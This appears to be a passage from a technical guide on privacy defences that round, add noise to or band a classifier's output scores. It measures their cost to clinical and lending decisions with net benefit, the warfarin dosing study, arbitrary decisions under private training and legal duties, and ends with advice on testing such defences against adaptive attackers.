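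Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this only for two possible truths, such as disease and no disease. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending the result to more than two truths for sources with a finite number of outcomes. It then removes the restriction on the number of outcomes.

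Under the theorem, altering a score doesn't always make a decision worse. For example, reporting 82% as 80% makes no difference to a clinic that scans anyone scoring 10% or more. The theorem applies only if the released score depends on nothing but the true score and independent randomness. Neighborhood Blending averages in the scores of similar training records, and randomised smoothing classifies extra copies of the input. Both add information, so they could in principle make a score more useful.

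Blackwell's result applies to one person deciding alone. In a game with several players, extra information can hurt the player who gets it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms that make the same product at the same cost. If they set their production levels simultaneously, they earn equal profits. If one firm sees the other's choice first, the other can exploit this by committing early, and the better-informed firm ends up worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, note that extra information can't hurt the player who gets it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

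A clinic with an attacker among its users is also in a game, because an accurate public score helps the attacker as well as the doctor. The theorem shows that the doctor can't gain from rounding or noise, but it doesn't show that altering scores is a mistake. The operator should therefore find out how much the doctor loses.

### Net benefit in a thousand patients

To calculate the loss, suppose the clinic sees 1,000 patients and that the true scores are accurate.

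| True risk | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 |
| 7% | 200 | 14 |
| 13% | 100 | 13 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 |

With the true scores, the clinic scans the 200 patients who score 13% or above. It finds 63 of the 89 cases, misses 26 and does 137 needless scans.

Net benefit combines these counts into one number. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, recommend it for judging tests and prediction models. For n patients and a decision threshold p_t, it is

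net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p_t / (1 − p_t)

TP is the number of true positives (cases the clinic scans) and FP is the number of false positives (needless scans). The last factor converts needless scans into the same units as cases found, and it follows from the threshold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that is 4 times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, which leads to a threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. A clinic that scans at 10% is treating a missed case as 9 times as bad as a needless scan. For the true scores, the net benefit is

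63/1,000 − (137/1,000) · (1/9) = 0.0478

That is equivalent to finding 47.8 cases per 1,000 patients with no needless scans. The table compares this with the result when the clinic keeps its 10% threshold but sees only altered scores. The figures for random defences are averages.

| What the clinic acts on | Cases missed | Needless scans | Net benefit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 26 | 137 | 0.0478 | 93.5% |
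| Scores rounded to one decimal | 12 | 323 | 0.0411 | 93.5% |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.1 | 26 | 137 | 0.0476 | 93.5% |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.5 | 27 | 164 | 0.0440 | 93.1% |
| Random logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 52 | 34 | 0.0337 | 93.5% |
| Label only | 57 | 8 | 0.0311 | 93.5% |
| Nothing, and scans everyone | 0 | 911 | −0.0122 | – |
| Nothing, and scans no one | 89 | 0 | 0 | – |

Random logit scaling doubles the number of missed cases and removes about 30% of the net benefit, while accuracy stays at 93.5%. This is only slightly better than returning the label alone. The larger amount of Laplace noise is the only alteration that changes accuracy, but it removes less net benefit than rounding or random scaling.

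Rounding finds 14 more cases but adds 186 needless scans, or about 13 for each extra case. The clinic's threshold implies that finding a case justifies only 9 needless scans, so by that standard rounding is not an improvement. If the clinic thinks the trade is worthwhile, it should lower its threshold openly.

The totals also don't show which patients are affected. With noise of scale 0.5, the number of missed cases rises by less than one, but about four patients who would have been diagnosed go home without a scan, while about three others with lower scores get one by chance. These changes nearly cancel out in the net benefit calculation, though a patient with a 13% risk who missed a scan because of the noise would have good reason to object to treating them that way.

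The loss of net benefit also depends on the threshold. In this group of patients, rounding to one decimal would not reduce net benefit for a clinic that scans at 5% or at 20%, because it moves no patient's score across either threshold. Researchers therefore often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. An operator whose users have different thresholds should calculate the whole curve, with and without the defence.

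### Decisions that use a ranking or the number itself

Net benefit doesn't cover every use of a score. A clinic with too few scanners might scan patients in order of risk, highest first. Rounding would leave the patients at 7% and 13% tied. Random logit scaling preserves the order of the classes within each answer, but it scales each patient's logits by a different factor, so a patient at 13% would rank above one at 30% about 19% of the time.

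Other decisions use the probability directly. A hospital could add up its patients' risks to plan how many beds it needs. The true scores add up to 89 cases, which is the correct number. After rounding they add up to 80, and after random logit scaling to only about 48, because most of the scaling factors push small risks towards zero. When a model recommends a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, its output is the dose itself, with no threshold applied, so even a small error changes the recommendation.

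### What calibration error misses

Calibration means that among patients with a reported risk of 10%, about 10% have the disease. To measure it, researchers sort the scores into bins and compare the average score in each bin with what happened. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, do this for medical images using the score of the predicted class and how often that class is correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

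ECE = Σ_k (n_k / n) · |observed frequency in bin k − average score in bin k|

Rounding the clinic's disease risks to one decimal gives an ECE of only 0.015. Of the 300 patients with a reported risk of 10%, 27 (9%) have the disease, so the rounded score is nearly right on average. However, it is wrong for every patient, and the bin mixes 200 people who don't meet the threshold with 100 who do.

A useless score can have no calibration error. If the classifier reported 8.9% for all 1,000 patients, the ECE would be zero because 89 of them have the disease, but the clinic would scan no one.

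Expected calibration error (ECE) can reveal little about individual answers, as Dashtbani and colleagues' tests of random logit scaling show. On CIFAR-10, scaling raised the ECE from 0.027 to 0.040 on average. Plain logit noise left the ECE almost unchanged, at 0.026, although it altered individual answers slightly more than scaling did on average and changed some labels. AAA, which also tries to keep the top score calibrated, reduced the ECE to 0.022.

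These averages also depend on the test images. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier gives most photographs a top score close to 1, and multiplying the logits hardly changes a score of 0.999. Random scaling changed the confidence vector by 0.022 on average and by 0.68 at most, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A clinic whose patients mostly have uncertain results should expect changes closer to the larger figure.

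Keeping the label places very little limit on how bad calibration can become. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attackers who alter an input to distort the classifier's confidence without changing its label. They prove that for a classifier with accuracy q and K classes, such an attack can raise the ECE as high as

1 − q/K

This happens when every wrong answer has a confidence of 100% and every right answer has the lowest confidence that still keeps it the top-scoring class. With two classes and 93.5% accuracy, the limit is 0.53. Their attackers change the input, but the calculation depends only on the resulting scores, so it also applies to a label-preserving defence with no limit on distortion.

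### What the Brier score misses

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported risk p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower values of this measure are better. Unlike calibration error, it penalises a classifier that reports 8.9% for everyone, because that classifier doesn't separate the sick from the healthy. On average, it is lowest when the reported risks equal the true ones, so random noise can't improve it in the long run.

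However, the Brier score barely changes when errors are small. Hoessly (2026) shows in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that moving a perfect prediction by e raises the expected score by e². In the clinic, reporting 9% for the 100 patients at 13% would raise the Brier score by 0.00016 and deny a scan to 13 people with the disease. Reporting 60% for the 40 patients at 80% would raise the score by ten times as much but change no decisions.

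The Brier score also penalises overestimates and underestimates of risk equally, so the more dangerous error can get the better score. Hoessly discusses a patient whose true risk is 10%. A prediction of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, and a prediction of 25% has a worse score of 0.1125. A clinician using a 10% threshold would send the patient home based on the 0% prediction, even though it has the better score.

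Assel and colleagues found the same problem when they compared two tests for a disease that affects 20% of patients. One test detects 50% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people, while the other detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 50% of healthy people.

| | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at a 10% threshold (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 50%, clears 95% | 0.14 | 0.096 |
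| Finds 95%, clears 50% | 0.41 | 0.146 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.111 |

The Brier score favours the test that misses half the cases. At a 10% threshold, where missing a case is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, that test is worse than treating everyone without testing. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) found that the usual version of the F score, another popular measure, also favoured the less sensitive test for a cancer where sensitivity mattered most.

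An operator can still use the Brier score and calibration error to detect that a defence has changed the scores, but not to show that the change is harmless, because neither measure depends on the decision threshold.

### Deciding before altering the score

The simplest remedy is to apply the threshold to the true score, as suggested earlier for the lesion classifier. If the clinic also wants to display a score, it can alter the displayed score afterwards. The net benefit then stays at 0.0478 however strong the defence is, as long as staff follow the system's decision.

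People may not follow a decision if the displayed score contradicts it. A doctor who sees "urgent scan" next to a risk of 0.007% will probably suspect an error and cancel the scan. The displayed score should therefore stay on the same side of the threshold as the true one. The designer of a crafted perturbation could add this as a constraint, just as label-preserving defences keep the top class. Otherwise, it would be better to show the decision without a score.

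The decision is itself a label, with its boundary at 10% instead of 50%, so label-only attacks work on it too. Releasing it alongside the ordinary label reveals more than releasing either one alone. In the two-feature referral model described earlier, an attacker who saw only the top class could never learn the overall size of the parameters. If the service also released a decision at a known threshold of 10%, the attacker could find both boundaries. For lesions with an irregularity of 0, these are at widths of 13.33 mm and 6.01 mm. The log-odds change by 2.197 over those 7.32 mm, so w₁ must be 2.197/7.32 = 0.3. The attacker can then work out every exact score. A service that releases the decision should therefore leave out the ordinary label.

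A decision based on the true score also has no differential privacy, even if the displayed score does. The clinic can keep the overall guarantee only if the attacker never sees the decision, for instance because the system sends the order straight to the scanning department.

The remedy also requires everyone to agree on the threshold in advance. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. A doctor may also want to combine the score with information the classifier lacks, such as that the patient's mother had the disease. That doctor needs the true score, which the clinic can provide through a separate login. The clinic should also store the true scores securely, since it can't apply a new threshold later if it has kept only the altered ones.

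### Rounding at the threshold

Rounding to one decimal harms the clinic because it puts the edges of the groups at 5% and 15%, on either side of the threshold. If the operator puts an edge at 10%, rounding no longer changes the decision. The service could return one of three bands:

- under 10%
- from 10% to under 30%
- 30% or more

The patient scored at 13% falls in the middle band and gets the scan, while those scored at 7% fall in the lowest band and don't. The net benefit is again 0.0478. Three bands give an attacker fewer possible answers than the eleven values from 0.0 to 1.0, and in this case the coarser output is also more useful.

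Always rounding down to one decimal would also keep the decision correct, but it would show the patients with a 7% risk as having no risk. A band avoids that false impression.

Bands are especially useful against attackers who need detail that doctors don't, such as the small differences between very high scores that help the likelihood-ratio attack. As with ordinary rounding, attackers can still search for the edges between bands, and each extra band adds another edge.

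The choice of bands favours some users over others. A doctor who wants to scan at 5% learns nothing useful from "under 10%" and would do better with ordinary rounding, which has a boundary at 5%. Neither output is a garbling of the other, because only rounding separates 2% from 7% and only the bands separate 7% from 13%. By Blackwell's theorem, each is therefore better for some decision, so no general measure can settle which one an operator should use. The operator has to ask which thresholds people apply.

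### Recalibrating altered scores

Recalibration adjusts reported scores to match observed outcomes. The standard methods Obadinma and colleagues list include temperature scaling and histogram binning. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, chosen using records with known outcomes. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. Dashtbani and colleagues suggest that applications that rely on well-calibrated scores may need extra calibration on top of random logit scaling, or a more careful choice of the random factor.

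Recalibration can correct a consistent error. If a defence always multiplied the logits by 5, dividing them by 5 would restore every score. But an attacker could do the same, so a defence that users can completely reverse offers no protection against anyone who knows how it works.

If the alteration has destroyed information, recalibration can only make the scores right on average. The 300 patients with a rounded risk of 10% have an average risk of 9%, so recalibration would report 9% for all of them and the clinic would scan none. The net benefit would rise from 0.0411 to 0.0444, recovering half of the loss from rounding. But patients who should be scanned, such as the one at 13%, would now go home without a scan, and missed cases would rise from 12 to 39.

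Recalibration achieves even less for random logit scaling. With unlimited data, it would replace every reported risk between about 0.02% and 12.5% with 10.3%, since patients from all four lower-risk groups can receive scores in that range. The clinic would miss 27 cases instead of 52 but do 244 needless scans instead of 34. The net benefit would rise only from 0.0337 to 0.0345, and the patient at 13% would still go home 58% of the time. No rule based on the scaled scores alone could give this clinic a higher net benefit.

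A narrower range of factors would help more. With factors between 0.9 and 1.1, the reported risk of the 13% patient would never fall below 10%. But the scores would vary much less between queries, so an attacker would need fewer repeated queries to estimate the original score.

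## Evidence on costs in medicine and other high-stakes decisions

Those calculations used a thousand hypothetical patients. Few studies have measured how privacy noise affects real decisions, and most of those added the noise during training rather than to a classifier's outputs. The most thorough study concerns dosing of the blood thinner warfarin.

### The warfarin study

Warfarin is difficult to prescribe because the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose, then adjust it over several weeks using a measure of clotting time called INR. INR is about 1 in an untreated person, and the target for most patients on warfarin is 2 to 3.

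In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a linear regression model that predicts each patient's eventual dose. The model adds up weighted facts about the patient, including age, height, weight, race, other medicines and the variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They trained it on 2,644 patients and tested it on another 853. Without privacy protection, its predictions were off by 15.9% on average.

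Because the dose depends partly on the genes, someone who knows a patient's dose can work backwards. The attacker in the study has access to the model and knows the patient's stable dose and some background facts. The attacker lists every combination of traits that fits those facts, runs each one through the model, and picks the gene variant v with the largest total weight:

Σ π(y, f(x)) · Π_i p_i(x_i), summed over every candidate x that has variant v

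Here y is the patient's real dose and f(x) is the dose the model predicts for candidate x. π is the probability of a real dose of y when the model predicts f(x), and p_i is how common each trait is.

VKORC1 has three possible combinations. Always guessing the most common one is right 36% of the time, while the attack was right up to 58%. For CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing.

The VKORC1 attack was only about three percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so most of what the attacker learned came from the general link between the gene and the dose. Any accurate model of this kind has to contain that link, and differential privacy is not designed to hide such general facts. Noise strong enough to stop the attack was likely to make the dosing less accurate too.

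Fredrikson and colleagues tried two kinds of private training, with ε from 0.25 (strong privacy) to 100 (almost none). One added Laplace noise to the formula the regression minimises. The other made a noisy histogram of the patient records, generated artificial records from it, and trained an ordinary regression on those. With the noisy regression, the attack on VKORC1 beat guessing by only about five points at ε = 1, but at ε = 20 it worked nearly as well as it did without noise. The histogram method leaked more at every ε.

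### What happened to the simulated patients

The researchers simulated a 90-day, three-arm clinical trial, modelled on a real one, to find out how the noise would affect patients.

| Days | Fixed dose | Ordinary model | Private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 mg a day | Twice the predicted dose | Twice the privately predicted dose |
| 3–7 | Standard adjustment rules | Same rules, scaled to the prediction | Same rules, scaled to the private prediction |
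| 8–90 | Adjustment by INR | Adjustment by INR | Adjustment by INR |

A model of how the body handles warfarin calculated each simulated patient's INR from day to day. The researchers used rates from earlier studies of real patients to convert the INR into daily risks of stroke, bleeding and death. They added up these risks over the 90 days and compared the totals with those for the fixed dose.

| ε | Can the attacker infer VKORC1 from the noisy regression? | Risk compared with the fixed dose |
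|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Barely better than guessing | More strokes, bleeding and deaths with both methods |
| 5 | Yes, and better for training patients than for others | More strokes and deaths with both; more bleeding with the noisy regression only |
| 20 or more | Nearly as well as without noise | Fewer strokes and deaths with both; less bleeding with the histogram method only |

(The table counts only statistically significant differences.)

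At ε of 5 or less, private dosing raised these risks by up to 26%. The fixed dose uses no genetic data, so a hospital that wanted this level of privacy would have had better privacy and lower patient risk with the fixed dose than with the model. The model began to help patients only at ε = 20 or more, where it protected their genetic data very little.

These figures come from adding noise during the training of a model that predicts a dose, not a class, so they don't measure the harm from adding noise to a classifier's outputs. *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, a news article from the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, where Fredrikson worked, wrongly describes the noise as being added to the model's outputs. The two private training methods are also more than ten years old, and newer ones might do better.

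The study's method of judging the defence does carry over to output noise. Prediction error alone couldn't have shown whether the defence harmed patients, because overdoses and underdoses cause different harms and later adjustments might have corrected a bad first dose. The researchers had to follow the simulated patients to show that the harm outlasted the corrections. An equivalent test of output noise on the clinic's classifier would count late diagnoses and needless scans. It might find longer-lasting harm, since a patient on warfarin comes back for blood tests, but nobody may check on a patient who was refused a scan.

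### Decisions that depend on chance

Private training has a second drawback, which average results don't show. The noise is random, so training again on the same records produces a different model. The new model has the same privacy guarantee and may be about as accurate, but it may decide differently about a particular patient.

Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, measured this with a quantity they call disagreement:

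μ = 4p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of retrained models that give the person a positive decision. Disagreement is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if they split evenly, in which case a positive decision is as likely as a negative one.

They trained 5,000 logistic regressions at each value of ε, changing only the random noise. One test record was for a 56-year-old patient with a malignant breast tumour. At ε = 2.5, the models' disagreement on her record was about 0.55, meaning roughly 84% of them classified the tumour correctly. At ε = 0.5, disagreement was 0.97, with 58% of the models classifying the tumour as malignant and 42% as benign.

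The table gives averages for four sets of records, with AUC measuring how well the models rank positive cases above negative ones.

| Records | AUC at ε = 2.5 | Disagreement at ε = 2.5 | AUC at ε = 0.5 | Disagreement at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Skin diseases | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Credit approval | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

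The alarming credit result came from models that had only 489 training records and performed so poorly that nobody would have used them. The breast tumour result is more worrying, because a model with an AUC of 0.85 could seem usable. Half of the tumour patients had a disagreement of 0.04 or less, while one in twenty had 0.96 or more. An operator who looked only at the average would not know that the predictions for those patients were close to random.

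Better accuracy wouldn't necessarily solve this. Kulynych and colleagues found that, on artificial data, models within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy could still have a disagreement of 0.8 on some examples.

Privacy noise isn't the only cause of disagreement between models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients' results from medical models depend only on the random seed used in training. Ordinary logistic regression has a single best solution, so all the disagreement in the table comes from the noise. With a neural network, the operator should measure how much disagreement already exists before adding noise.

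### Two answers for the same patient

If a defence adds fresh noise to the output for every query, a patient who asks twice on the same day can get two different answers. Noise added during training does not cause this, because it is drawn once and the model is then fixed.

The arithmetic for one answer is otherwise very similar. Kulynych and colleagues show that if Gaussian noise of size σ goes into the parameters of a logistic regression, the probability of a positive decision is

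p = Φ(z / (‖x‖σ))

where z is the log-odds from the model without noise, ‖x‖ is the length of the input and Φ is the normal distribution function. When the length is 1, adding Gaussian noise of size σ directly to the log-odds of one answer gives exactly the same probability. (They call their method "output perturbation" because the parameters are the output of training. Results under that name often have nothing to do with altered answers.)

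When output noise is drawn anew for each query, two queries about the same person give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is half of μ. In the earlier example, Laplace noise of scale 0.5 on the log-odds made the patient with a 13% risk miss a scan 28% of the time. If two doctors submit that patient's record separately, there is a 40% chance that only one will be told to order the scan.

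*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) objects that treating the same person differently on different occasions violates ordinary ideas of fairness. An operator can avoid this by fixing the noise for each input, but the paper notes that an earlier method of making random classifiers repeatable, by Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, typically gives similar people very different predictions. Noise seeded from a hash of the input has the same fault. Each patient's answer is repeatable but depends on chance as much as before, and two patients whose blood pressure differs by one point may get unrelated draws.

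Randomness can be fairer than consistency. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of several equally qualified job applicants, where a random choice seems better than always taking the first in alphabetical order. They also discuss Creel and Hellman's argument that if every lender used the same model, an applicant it wrongly rejected would be turned down everywhere, whereas if lenders' models disagreed, another lender might accept that person.

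Neither argument applies to the clinic, because its patients aren't competing for one job and whether they have the disease is a matter of fact. *Data as a Lever* (2025) argues that for factual questions, or where there is only one decision-maker, people prefer consistency even if it rests on an arbitrary choice, because it maintains trust. Output noise would also be a poor way to run a lottery for loans, because applicants wouldn't know they were in one and anyone who applied five times would get five draws.

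One advantage of output noise is that the operator can audit it with little computation. For differentially private training, Kulynych and colleagues had to retrain a model 5,000 times to guarantee an estimate of one person's disagreement to within 0.08, with 95% probability. An operator that adds output noise has the true score and knows the noise distribution, so it can calculate p for every patient in a moment. It could then refer patients with high disagreement to a doctor. However, it should not disclose the figures, because a patient's disagreement reveals how close the true score is to the threshold.

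### Which groups bear more of the cost

Since noise mostly changes borderline decisions, a group of patients with more borderline cases than another will get more wrong answers.

Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models*, analysed this for PATE, which trains a student model on noisy votes. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each count, the chance that the noise changes the winner is

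1 − Φ(margin / (√2 · σ))

where the margin is the difference between the two counts. In one of their experiments there were 150 classifiers and σ was 50. At those settings, the noise overturns a unanimous vote 1.7% of the time and a vote of 80 to 70 about 44% of the time. Suppose 10% of the cases in one group split 80 to 70, compared with 30% in another, and the votes on everyone else are unanimous. The noise then changes 6% of the labels in the first group and 14.5% in the second.

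Experiments on financial records, medical records and photographs of faces showed that some groups lost more accuracy than others. Using more classifiers makes the noise less likely to change a label. Stronger regularisation narrowed the gap between groups on credit card records, but it could lower accuracy. A student model learns from many labels, so a few wrong ones may do little harm, but a medical service that released the noisy votes directly would pass every changed label on to a patient.

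The evidence from medicine is thin and mixed. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found only five that examined fairness between groups. In a study of speech disorders, private training did disproportionate harm to some age groups. In a study of chest X-rays from several institutions, the loss of accuracy depended on how difficult the diagnosis was and was unrelated to the size of the group. The gaps between groups in that study stayed about the same at ε between 5 and 10, and some under-represented groups did better. The smallest group therefore won't necessarily suffer most.

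Small gaps between groups can also be misleading. In the contraceptive records that Kulynych and colleagues used, people aged 16 to 30 had higher disagreement than people in their thirties. The gap narrowed as privacy got stronger, but only because nearly everyone's result was becoming almost as random as a coin toss.

The choice of measure matters as much here as it did for the whole clinic. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which isn't about privacy defences, tested 117 chest X-ray models. On records from one hospital, none had a significant race difference in AUC, but 107 had one in false positives when both groups shared a decision threshold. At a second hospital, 54 did.

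AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can fail to reflect differences that appear at a decision threshold. Rounding and output noise cause harm by moving scores across that threshold. An operator should therefore count missed cases and unnecessary referrals in each group, with the defence on and off.

### Recent tests of noisy predictions

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 add noise to predictions, and the ones described here report only measures such as accuracy. None of them examines how the altered predictions affect a treatment, a loan or any other real decision. Of the 74 medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, 67 used private training (DP-SGD). The review also lists 19 tests of defences against attacks, only two of which used output perturbation.

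*Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) compares adding noise to confidence scores with adding noise to labels. PAC privacy is an alternative to differential privacy that limits how much information each answer reveals about the training data. When the limit was loose, noisy scores gave slightly better accuracy because they carry more information. When it was very tight, accuracy with noisy scores fell to chance on all three two-class tasks (incomes, bank marketing and film reviews), while noisy labels remained much more accurate. The paper attributes this to scores varying more than labels when the training data changes, which means scores need more noise to hide the data.

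This fits with the advice to apply the threshold before altering anything. But the benefit depends on setting the noise according to each answer's stability, as Wicker and colleagues did with retinal scans. The differentially private baseline in the PAC privacy paper also released labels but couldn't take advantage of their stability.

*Striking the Perfect Balance* (2025) studied a platform where several doctors contribute to medical predictions. Adding noise made the model harder to copy, but the predictions were relatively poor even when nobody was attacking.

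Other medical results give a rough idea of how much privacy protection can reduce accuracy, though most come from private training. In the studies Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, AUC on one set of chest X-rays fell from 0.897 to 0.874 at ε = 7.9 and to 0.840 at ε = 0.5. For skin lesion photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and to about 43% at ε = 3.

*Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds* (2026) tested models that predict how soon patients will have an event such as a relapse or death. At ε of 1 or less, the models ranked patients at or near chance level. The paper's "output perturbation" version sets its noise by how much one patient changes the model's coefficients, so here again the term doesn't refer to altering the model's answers.

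### How doctors use a displayed risk

The harm from altering a score also depends on whether anyone acts on the exact number. Some doctors have a precise threshold. *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* reports interviews with British general practitioners (GPs) about software that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, where a risk of 3% is the threshold for an urgent referral.

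Rounding to one decimal place would be dangerous in such a tool, because every patient with a risk from 3% to just under 5% would appear to have no risk. Laplace noise of scale 0.5 would again move about 28% of patients with a 4% risk below the 3% threshold, because in log-odds 4% is about as far above 3% as 13% is above a 10% threshold.

The GPs were less sure about showing the number to patients. Some thought it made the discussion more open, and one felt patients had a right to it because "it's their risk". More thought patients would misunderstand the number or worry about it. One avoided percentages so as not to get "nailed down", which suggests some doctors treat the score as one piece of evidence and want room to depart from it.

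*The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* reports the views of GPs and people who had experienced depression on similar tools. Most didn't think every patient needed a number, and some in both groups preferred a few simple categories. One participant said "low, medium, and high is more than sufficient".

*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* found, however, that verbal descriptions without numbers may give patients an inaccurate idea of their risk, and that combining words and numbers works better. An operator who replaces scores with bands could label each band with a word and a range, such as "medium: 10% to under 30%". This would satisfy most of the preferences in the interviews and still hide the exact score from an attacker.

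These studies offer some support for bands, but they are about conversations with patients. They don't test whether doctors decide differently when they see a band instead of an exact score, and they don't cover noisy scores. It would be useful to know whether a doctor who sees 13% on Monday and 7% on Tuesday for the same record would suspect the software, repeat the query until the answer looked right, or believe the latest score.

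### Legal duties on accuracy and consistency

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness and many medical devices that use AI. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Staff who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly.

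The same article requires protection against evasion and attacks on confidentiality, so an operator could cite it as a reason to alter outputs. The Act doesn't settle how much accuracy a provider may give up for this protection. A provider should at least measure the stated accuracy with the defence on. It should also tell staff if the scores they see are rounded or noisy, because a doctor who doesn't know about the noise can't interpret the score correctly.

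These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires developers to design medical software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. Fresh noise on each query is hard to reconcile with repeatability if it can change a diagnosis. Noise fixed for each input would meet the requirement's wording more easily than its purpose, because any wrong diagnosis it caused would be repeated every time.

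### Lenders' duty to give reasons

In the United States, lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

Suppose a lender requires a 70% probability of repayment. An applicant's true score is 71%, but output noise lowers it to 68% and the lender refuses the loan. The lender's software then lists the factors that lowered the score most, perhaps high debts and a short credit history. Those factors did lower the score, but the applicant would have got the loan without the noise, so the lender would find it hard to defend them as the principal reasons for the refusal. Even if the applicant paid off some debt, another unlucky draw could lead to a second refusal.

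Rounding causes a milder problem because the lender can explain it. If the lender rounds scores to one decimal place and approves anyone at 0.7 or above, its real threshold is 0.65. The reasons it gives for its decisions can still be true if it works them out from that threshold.

European law also limits how far a lender can hide its scoring to stop people from copying the model. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to automated credit decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, though the company doesn't have to publish its algorithm. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. If the company adds noise before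 making the decision, the noise is part of the procedure applied, and an honest explanation would have to mention it.

Like the clinic, a lender can avoid these difficulties by using the true score to make the decision and work out the reasons for it, and altering only what it shows to others.

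## Testing a defence before relying on it

Altering only the displayed scores leaves the classifier's decision unchanged, but it may not stop an attacker. Published results are a weak guide to whether it will. MemGuard, for example, appeared to reduce membership inference to random guessing until Song and Mittal attacked it with better methods. An operator should therefore test the defence on its own classifier, at the setting it plans to use.

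### Fixing the attacker's knowledge and budget

The operator should describe the attacker before running any attack, because assuming a weak attacker is tempting afterwards. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing evasion defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The operator can still keep a small secret, such as the key that seeds fixed noise, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from the outputs. A secret list of numbers added to every output would not qualify, because an attacker who can predict the normal output could find the numbers by subtraction.

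A test should set the attacker's query budget separately from the number of different inputs the attacker has. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) shows why, using a defence that alters a language model's text to spoil copies trained on it. In the original test, the attacker asked each of 5,231 maths questions once, and the defence lowered the copy's accuracy by about 40%. Libon and colleagues deleted repetitive passages from the answers, which needs no queries, and allowed twice as many queries for the same questions. The copy then regained almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest of the five defence settings they tested.

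They also suggest a minimum query budget for the attacker. If noise makes honest users ask 1.5 times on average to get a usable answer, the test should allow the attacker at least 1.5 queries per input. The attacker described earlier, with 5,000 lesion photographs and a budget of 9,000 queries, has 1.8 queries per photograph, which is above this minimum.

### Labels first, then repeated queries

The operator should run label-only attacks first. A label-preserving defence can't affect them, so the leakage measured in one run is a minimum for every setting of the defence. If that minimum is unacceptable, the operator needs to retrain the classifier or restrict access to it, because tuning the scores can't lower the minimum.

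The next step is to average out the noise. If the defence draws new noise for every query, the tester sends the same input repeatedly. If the noise is fixed for each input, the tester changes a pixel or two each time.

In copying and evasion attacks, repeating a query leaves fewer queries for other inputs. *RobPI* (2026) gives the example of an evasion attacker with 300 queries, who can test 300 changes to an image by querying each once but only 60 by querying each five times. *CREDIT* (2026) similarly argues that repeats leave a copying attacker with fewer different inputs to learn from. The tester should therefore try 1, 10 and 100 repeats within the same total query budget and report whichever works best for the attacker. A membership attacker with one target loses very little by repeating a query.

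### Training the attack on a defended copy

An attacker who knows the defence can train copies of the classifier and run the same defence on them. The attacker can then learn how the altered scores differ between members and non-members of the training set.

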